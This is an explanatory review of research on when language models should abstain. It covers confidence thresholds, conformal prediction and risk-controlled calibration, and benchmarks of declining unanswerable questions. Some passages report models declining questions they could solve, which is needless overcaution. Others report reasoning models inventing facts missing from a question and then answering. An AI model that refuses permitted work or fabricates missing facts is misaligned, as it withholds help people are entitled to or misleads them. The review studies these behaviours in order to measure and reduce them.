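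Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems and measured how much abstention improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a hard maths test, the gain was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio more than doubled for the small model and rose by about a quarter for GPT-5. The measure reflects how well each model separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, but it ignores how many questions the model gets right to begin with, so the result doesn't make the small model a better adviser. On SimpleQA, which doesn't test maths, the small model's calibration error matched those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

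Wu and colleagues blamed the failure of thresholds in the prompt on noisy training, and *Honesty over Accuracy* argued that a single model lacks the capacity to follow every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a simpler cause, the way the usual algorithm scales rewards. It samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the model receives signals of +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the division cancels the larger penalty and the signals are again +1 and −1. The size of the penalty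 affects the signals only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues drop the division and gradually shrink the rewards at high thresholds during training, so that the largest penalties don't outweigh the rest. The shrinking doesn't change the best decision, because it multiplies all the rewards for a given threshold by the same positive number. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

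That settles the argument about capacity, at least for moving in the right direction, but a user who requests 90% accuracy gets 81% on average. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 9, 100 answers at that accuracy score −90.

### Incentives in the prompt

Most operators can't retrain the model they use, so they can only change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that combines a request for stated confidence, a payoff for each outcome, and five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The main version gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 70%.

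After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, to check whether the answer it withheld was correct. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The score is the total of the announced payoffs over 100 questions, so a model that always abstained would score 40.

| Method | GPT-5 mini, coverage | Selective risk | Score | Llama 3 8B, coverage | Selective risk | Score |
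|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | −5 | 96% | 68% | −34 |
| "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 45 | 0.2% | 12% | 40 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 37 | 45% | 57% | 16 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 34 | 45% | 52% | 21 |

Llama declined almost everything when simply told it could say "I don't know", so a prompt that works well with one model can make another useless. I-CALM avoided that extreme. Zong and colleagues report that, at the same coverage, its abstention quality was on average 28.7% higher than that of a threshold on stated confidence. They measure quality as the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. The results varied widely by model, with gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. Under the payoffs it announced, I-CALM also scored below always abstaining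 with all three models.

The models don't seem to work out a threshold from the payoffs. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when its confidence was above 99%, but the share of errors it withheld barely moved, from 48.1% to 47.4%. Raising the abstention payoff from 0.4 to 40 increased the share of errors withheld to 77.6%. But no answer could then score more than a fortieth of what "I don't know" would, so the model should always have abstained, and it still gave 67.7% of the answers it had right. Moon found that small open models also didn't respond to stated thresholds.

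Asking the model to state its confidence as a number still helped. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56% and was worse at choosing which ones to decline. An operator can also use the number to apply the threshold in software, where a penalty of 100 changes the decision as it should.

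## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Most of the confidence scores described so far are too inaccurate to compare directly with a 90% threshold. An operator can instead run the system on a calibration set, see how often it was wrong at each threshold, and choose a threshold with a low enough error rate after allowing for chance. Statistical methods can calculate that allowance for any score, because they use the score only to rank answers.

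### Conformal prediction for a diagnosis

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Its most widely used form is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain step by step in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four possible causes of a patient's breathlessness. The operator has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, none used in training, and wants the set to contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients.

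For each past case, the operator calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of cases and α is the share of patients for whom the set may miss the right diagnosis. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new patient.

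Suppose the model gives one patient probabilities of 0.82 for pneumonia, 0.10 for heart failure, 0.05 for asthma and 0.03 for a blood clot in the lung. Only pneumonia is in the set, so the system gives that answer. For another patient the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The set contains three diagnoses, and a system that answers only when the set contains one diagnosis will abstain or pass the list to a doctor. The operator decides how large a set is too large, and may decide that the system need not abstain if all three diagnoses call for the same treatment.

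The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population as the past cases is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores. There is therefore a 90% chance that the new score is no higher than the 90th lowest old score, however good or bad the model is.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If no scores are tied, the probability that the set contains the right diagnosis lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90% and 91%. Statisticians call this probability marginal coverage, but "coverage" can also mean the share of questions a system answers. Marginal coverage is an average over new patients and over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For any one calibration set of 99 cases, the true probability will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

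The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each patient. If 5% of patients have a blood clot in the lung, the system could leave that diagnosis out every time and still include the right one for 90% of patients overall. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this simple score tends to miss the right answer more often than intended in hard groups and less often in easy ones. They describe an alternative that adds diagnoses from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a calibrated limit.

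The guarantee doesn't limit selective risk either. Suppose the system answers only when the set contains a single diagnosis, which happens for 50 of 100 patients. A 90% guarantee allows ten misses among the 100, and all ten could be among the 50 patients who get an answer, for an error rate of 20%. Conformal sets are useful for measuring uncertainty, as Machcha and colleagues do with medical exam questions, but an operator who wants to limit the error rate of the answers users receive needs a different method.

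### Testing thresholds for selective risk

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance and treats each one as unsafe until the calibration set shows otherwise. If the target is a selective risk of 5%, the test calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true risk were 5%. For answers that are either right or wrong, the binomial distribution gives this p-value exactly:

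p = P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if each has a 5% chance of being wrong)

Suppose a dosing chatbot produces these results on 1,000 calibration questions.

| Threshold | Answers (n) | Errors (k) | Observed selective risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.85 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 0.032 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 0.29 |

The observed risk alone does not justify choosing 0.80. It is 4.5%, which is below the target, but a system with a true risk of 5% would do at least this well 29% of the time.

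One test at the 0.05 level passes an unsafe threshold at most 5% of the time, but with four tests the chance of passing at least one unsafe threshold can be higher. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of candidates, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0125. The thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass, and the operator chooses 0.90, at which the model answers 40% of questions.

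Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, usually strictest first, tests each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.85 now passes as well, which raises coverage to 60%. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one tested passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Continuing after a failure would give later thresholds more chances to pass by luck.

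The guarantee holds whatever order the thresholds are tested in, as long as the operator fixes the order before seeing the results. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that the risk need not fall steadily as the threshold rises. A poor order only makes the procedure stop too soon. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tests a system for silencing false alarms in intensive care. At a 5% limit, a strictest-first sequence would have stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the strictest setting silenced no alarms and so left nothing to test. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide the 0.05 among them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) skips any threshold with so few answers that it would fail the test even with no errors.

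The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 95% confidence, the chosen threshold has a true selective risk of at most 5%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that instead limits the risk averaged over possible calibration sets. The paper acknowledges that Learn-then-Test may suit a fixed deployment better, because it certifies the threshold in use. Learn-then-Test also kept more answers than a version of the new method in 51 of 60 combinations of dataset, model and target.

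### How many answers a guarantee takes

If the true error rate is 5%, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. An operator therefore needs at least 59 answers without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation with 0.99ⁿ gives 299 answers. If any of the answers are wrong, the operator needs a larger sample.

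| Errors found | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures are for a single threshold. Testing 20 candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction raises the minimums from 59 to 117 and from 299 to 597. Only answers above the threshold count toward these minimums, so a system that answers 20% of questions needs about 1,500 calibration questions to produce 299 answers. Planning for the minimum is also risky, because a system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of giving 59 correct answers in a row. It would often fail to show that it meets a 5% limit.

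The answers must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of 60 dosing questions provide little more evidence than the 60 originals. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests using only one answer per problem. At its main target, the Bonferroni correction approved no answering rule in any of 300 trial calibrations, while one fixed sequence approved a rule in 23 of them and another did so in 22. At a target of 0.5%, no sequence approved a rule in any trial.

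When every threshold fails the test, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* uses the observed error rate to judge whether more data would help. If the rate is already above the limit, the model or its score probably has to improve. If it is below the limit, a larger calibration set may be enough.

### Withholding an answer or removing claims

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, were among the first to use these methods to decide when a language model should abstain. Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once at temperature zero and ten more times at a higher temperature. The score was the number of extra answers that the model itself judged to match the first. The system abstains below a threshold, which is the lowest one that satisfies

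(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. This limits generalized risk, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, but only on average over calibration sets. The method can't limit selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises and the method requires a measure that never does.

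Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.7% of the puzzles when it used an estimate of the number of matches, and on 21.9% when it used the probability of the whole reply. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. With only 15 calibration questions, abstention on the puzzles averaged 49.5%, because a 10% limit then allows no errors.

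Those results depended on an automatic judge. After checking 100 answers by hand, the researchers concluded that the true error rate on the puzzles could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate of 8.2%, so it might have exceeded the 10% limit. If a judge marks wrong answers as correct, a threshold chosen using its grades will let too many errors through.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep the reply but remove its doubtful claims. GPT-4 splits its own answer into claims, then counts how many of five further answers contain each one. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true. They then choose one cut-off for future answers, using the same position formula as for the diagnoses. With α = 0.2, at least 80% of the filtered answers contain no false claim, on average, though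 this counts answers with no claims left as correct.

On short biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 30% to 80% and removed around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his profession and newspaper. Mohri and Hashimoto marked only 50 answers for each dataset and calibrated on random halves of them. The share of correct answers varied between halves with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so calibrating on a single set with a target of 80% could easily give 71%.

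In medical advice, removing a claim can do harm even if everything left is true. A filtered reply could state the usual dose of paracetamol but omit the warning that people with liver disease may need less. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers only false statements.

### Valid guarantees from poor scores

These guarantees hold even if the score is useless. Suppose the system for breathless patients gave each of the four diagnoses a random number instead of a probability. To include the right diagnosis 90% of the time, it would have to include each diagnosis about 90% of the time, so the average set would contain 3.6 of the four. A system that answers only when the set contains a single diagnosis would answer for only about 0.4% of patients, and it would be right for a quarter of those.

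A random score gives the same selective risk at every threshold. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, no threshold meets a 5% limit, and Learn-then-Test will approve no threshold in at least 95% of calibrations. The system then declines every question, which, as Zong and colleagues note, trivially satisfies the limit.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, measured how many questions models can still answer under such a limit. They used semantic entropy over ten answers as the score and an exact binomial bound to choose the threshold. The table shows results with a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. Coverage and selective risk are averages over the splits in which at least one threshold passed.

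| Model | Error rate with no threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Divisions with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 24% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | – | – | 100 |

How much a system can answer depends on more than its accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B made fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B but could answer less than half as many questions, presumably because its score was worse at picking out the errors. Coverage also depends on the choice of bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser, OpenChat's coverage fell from 65.5% to 48.8%, and seven divisions had no acceptable threshold.

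The selective risk of 5.5% for Vicuna-13B is above the limit. Only 14 divisions produced a threshold, and their calibration halves probably happened to contain few errors. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires a fixed list of thresholds and a correction for testing several of them, but their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set without a correction and doesn't stop at the first failure. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm. An operator who wants the guarantee should use one of the two corrections and may have to accept lower coverage.

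### When future questions differ

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set, in the same proportions. Suppose 90% of a dosing chatbot's answers in the calibration set are about adults and 3% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about children and 20% of those are wrong. The selective risk is 4.7%, just under a 5% limit. If a parenting site starts linking to the chatbot and the share of answers about children rises to 30%, the selective risk rises to 8.1%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

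The calibration set contains no questions about a new drug, so the guarantee does not limit the error rate on those questions. The model may still be confident in its answers if the drug's name resembles that of an older one.

When a law changes, the correct answer can change while the question and the model's confidence stay the same. If a legislature cuts a filing deadline from 60 days to 30, a model that always answers 60 days will still have perfect agreement among its answers. The calibration set will also list 60 days as correct until someone updates it.

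A provider may also update the model without telling the operator. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee requires a fixed model and a fixed way of sampling from it. A new version could be more accurate but give higher scores to its errors, so the old threshold would let different answers through. The operator can run the calibration questions again, but someone has to mark the new answers. Using a fixed version of the model is safer where the provider offers one.

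*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, describes methods for handling some of these changes. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration questions that have become more common. In the example of the parenting site, each answer about a child would count three times as much as before. This works only if the correct answers haven't changed and the calibration set contains enough questions of the kinds that have become more common, so it can't help with a new drug or a new law. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its strictness as errors are found, but a chatbot that gives dosing advice rarely gets feedback on which of its answers were wrong.

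### Guarantees for subgroups

Ashby and colleagues point out that a finite calibration set cannot give an exact guarantee for every individual patient. An operator can, however, get one for each group by calibrating the groups separately, which is called Mondrian calibration. The groups can be types of patient or diagnoses. Grouping by diagnosis would fix the earlier problem, because the sets would then have to include a blood clot in the lung for 90% of the patients who have one.

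*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) uses exact binomial tests within each group to control selective risk. Its guarantee requires errors within a group to be independent, but they often aren't when several answers come from the same document. Several answers to one patient could also share a mistake.

Guaranteeing an error rate for each group separately takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence for each group that the error rate is below 1%, the operator needs at least 299 answers per group without an error, or 2,990 for ten groups. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all ten guarantees hold, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 528 answers per group, or 5,280 in total. Random sampling takes even more questions when a group is rare. If people with kidney disease ask 2% of the questions and the system answers half of them, the operator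 would need about 29,900 questions to get 299 answers for that group.

Deliberately collecting questions from rare groups is cheaper. The system can defer for those users until it has enough of their questions. Thirty correct answers in a row about kidney patients show only that the error rate is below about 9.5%, and that limit is too high for a service that promises at most 5%.

### Monitoring after release

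The operator should have pharmacists mark a new random sample of the chatbot's answers every month. Suppose selective risk was 3% at release, the limit is 5%, and the operator investigates whenever a sample of 100 answers contains eight or more errors. If the risk is still 3%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of months. A rise to 10% would trigger an investigation in the first month 79% of the time, but a rise to 6% would do so only 25% of the time. Small samples can therefore help detect a sudden failure, but they can't reliably confirm that the system still meets its limit.

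The operator can also track coverage, the share of questions above the threshold, without marking any answers. If coverage jumps from 60% to 75% in a week, either the model or its users have changed, and the operator should recalibrate before relying on the threshold again. A new law may leave coverage unchanged, so someone also has to follow legal changes and correct the reference answers.

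## How often current models decline when they should

Without a calibrated threshold, a chatbot abstains only if the model writes that it can't give a definite answer. Researchers test this by asking questions that have no definite answer, or whose answer the model may not know, and counting how often it declines. The best models of late 2026 are much better than those of 2025 at declining factual questions they would get wrong. There is less evidence that models notice when a question leaves out a necessary fact, and most of it comes from older or smaller models.

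### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with questions that a model should answer. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The table lists the six kinds of question, with an invented health-advice example of each.

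| Kind | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established it | What will cure Alzheimer's disease? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why does paracetamol contain ibuprofen? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Is this medicine under recall this week? |
| Subjective | It depends on personal values | Is a longer life worth constant nausea? |
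| Underspecified context | The situation lacks a key detail | A child has a fever. How much syrup should she take? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know | Is the white one better? |

For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question, leaving only something like "How many tablets are left?" They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out what was missing, answered only part of the question or said "I don't know".

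Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If it made random mistakes 12% of the time on every dataset, all the measured abstention rates would fall between 12% and 88%, but some were close to 0% or 100%. Its error rate must therefore vary between datasets, and small differences between models are weak evidence that one abstains more than another.

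The main measure was recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Models also struggled with missing context, false premises and subjective questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more often than less accurate ones on maths problems with deleted context, but less often on questions about recent events.

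Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) describing when the model should abstain. This increased recall without causing much needless abstention. They doubt that the prompt improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty, but an operator can use it without retraining the model.

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current products.

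### Reasoning training and missing facts

Reasoning training made abstention worse in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models underlying them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, which reasoning training emphasises. They often invented facts missing from the question and then solved the problem.

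Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, but an operator who used those doubts as a warning could get false alarms. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more needless abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

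One possible cause is a reward that favours definite answers, a version of the grading problem described earlier. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of open models with a copy released after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, then declined after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. However, on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example replies. Those examples may have included too few such questions.

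In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from another benchmark, whose unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one number removed. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Even so, every reasoning model did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions did better on the unanswerable ones overall, although that result came from four of the six pairs of models.

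Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training. Their main statistical comparison uses the gap between answering and abstaining, but that gap would also widen if the training only improved answers to answerable questions. AbstentionBench provides more direct evidence because it compares abstention itself before and after reasoning training.

They also gave 24 of the questions to people recruited online and analysed the replies of the 83 who passed an attention check. These people recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining, and wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Yet the models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

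The proposed remedy, SURE, is a reinforcement learning reward that the model earns for the right outcome and partly loses if it keeps reasoning after establishing whether a crucial fact is missing. In models with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters, SURE improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%, and the models answered about as well as before. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement might be smaller on patients' questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, probably a far higher share than a dosing service would receive.

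### Medical questions with an option to abstain

A model can easily decline a multiple-choice question that includes an "I do not know" option, but it may decline the wrong questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) added this option to 24,542 short medical questions and tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two models from early 2024. On numerical questions, such as how often a disease causes a symptom, Claude answered 64% and was right on 61% of those. GPT-4 answered 96% and was right on 57%.

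By their counts, GPT-4 correctly answered about 51% of the questions Claude declined, compared with 60% of the questions that both models answered. Claude was therefore declining somewhat harder questions, but it also declined many that GPT-4 could answer. Six doctors and medical students scored 82% on a sample of 100 questions when they could decline, and 78% when they had to guess.

Machcha and colleagues went further in their test, MedAbstain, by also removing facts. They used about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, and prepared each in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most important clue, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the clue to remove. The table gives results on AMBOSS when models answered without examples or written reasoning.

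| Model | Correct, original | Correct, option added | Abstained, option added | Abstained, option added and clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 63.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55.0% | 55.3% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.7% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.4% |

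The most accurate models never abstained, even when the clue was missing. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a statement that exactly one option was correct and a request for the model's best effort. The zero abstention rates may also reflect a recording error. In the runs with written reasoning, some of GPT-4o's results are identical to four decimal places with and without the clue, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

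The Qwen models did abstain, but they also declined many questions that weren't missing any information. With the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-14B declined 14.3% of questions and its accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 41% of the declined questions right, not far below its overall 54%. Qwen2.5-7B was better at choosing which questions to decline, since it would have got about 30% of them right, compared with 45% overall.

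Some questions can still be answered after a clue is removed, and GPT-4.1 still chose the right answer 60% of the time. Human annotators therefore reviewed 49 altered questions and considered abstention appropriate for 38. Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38 (13%), and on two of the other 11. The sample is small, but unlike the abstention rates in the table, this comparison uses human judgement of when abstention is appropriate.

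Two other conclusions in the paper need caution. Machcha and colleagues infer from larger conformal sets of plausible answers that the option to abstain makes models more uncertain. But adding an option also gives each set one more possible member. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which does little better than guessing, the average set grew from 5.1 to 6.1 options. They also report that Qwen's "thinking" mode slightly reduces abstention. On AMBOSS, however, the accuracy figures for thinking mode match the average of the models' runs with and without examples, so those figures probably don't measure thinking mode.

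### Abstaining on questions a model can solve

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a high abstention rate may be only a reaction to the prompt. They gave three lightweight models logic problems in which a set of statements makes a conclusion either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points across two sets of problems, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The table shows results for the harder set and for MedQA, where each question already had four options.

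| Model | Logic accuracy, without → with "Unknown" | Abstained | MedQA accuracy, without → with "Unknown" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 94.2% → 92.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% → 79.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 97.1% → 94.3% | 1.0% |

When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked the declined logic questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. They conclude that the models could answer but had learned to imitate abstention. As further evidence, they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. A separate classifier labeled 40.6% of the abstentions as following written reasoning that supported the correct answer.

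The evidence for imitation is weaker than it looks. A model that can work out a third of the answers and picks at random between two options for the rest would also get about 66% right. The models' accuracy across all the logic questions was about 79%, so they were declining questions that were harder for them. When one model chose "Cerulean", its output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is a sensible reading of an unexplained third option.

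Whether these abstentions are mistakes also depends on how much harm an error does. With the penalty of 9 used earlier, 100 answers with 66% accuracy score −240, while abstaining on all of them scores 0. At this accuracy, abstaining is better whenever an error does more than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. The added option made these models too cautious for a quiz, but the same caution would be right for drug doses.

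The experiment shows that abstention rates depend heavily on the format of the question. A test with four-option exam questions may therefore not predict how often a chatbot will decline to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone can take a second tablet.

### Factual questions and the hallucination rate

The clearest improvement is on questions of fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

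The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a new high of 13 soon afterwards. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

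Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% wrongly. Dividing that 22% by the 32% it doesn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of all its answers that are false.

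The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 50%. A very low rate doesn't guarantee a useful model either. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the September 2026 leaderboard, 1%, but this tiny model presumably could answer very few questions and declined almost all the rest.

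The next table converts the published figures into counts per 100 questions. For GPT-5.5, it combines figures from two sources. Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 57% in April 2026, and karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* attributes a hallucination rate of 86% to the same test. All the inputs are rounded, and partly correct answers count as declined.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Score if an error loses 9 |
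|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (older version of the test) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% | −276 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% | +17 |

Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors. It also scores higher than a model that always abstains, even when the penalty for an error is nine times the credit for a correct answer. None of the four leading models of late 2025 did so on SimpleQA at the same penalty, although its questions are different.

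Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered at least about half. Giving fewer full answers in exchange for fewer hallucinations is reasonable for a service whose users can phone a pharmacist.

Progress has been uneven across developers. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Artificial Analysis found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because of their accuracy. A year later, the most accurate Claude model still gives wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions whose answers it doesn't know.

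Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but they count errors differently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 60.1% of the model's answers to hard factual questions without web search as correct and 12.9% as unsure, which leaves 27% wrong. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the hallucination rate would be 68%.

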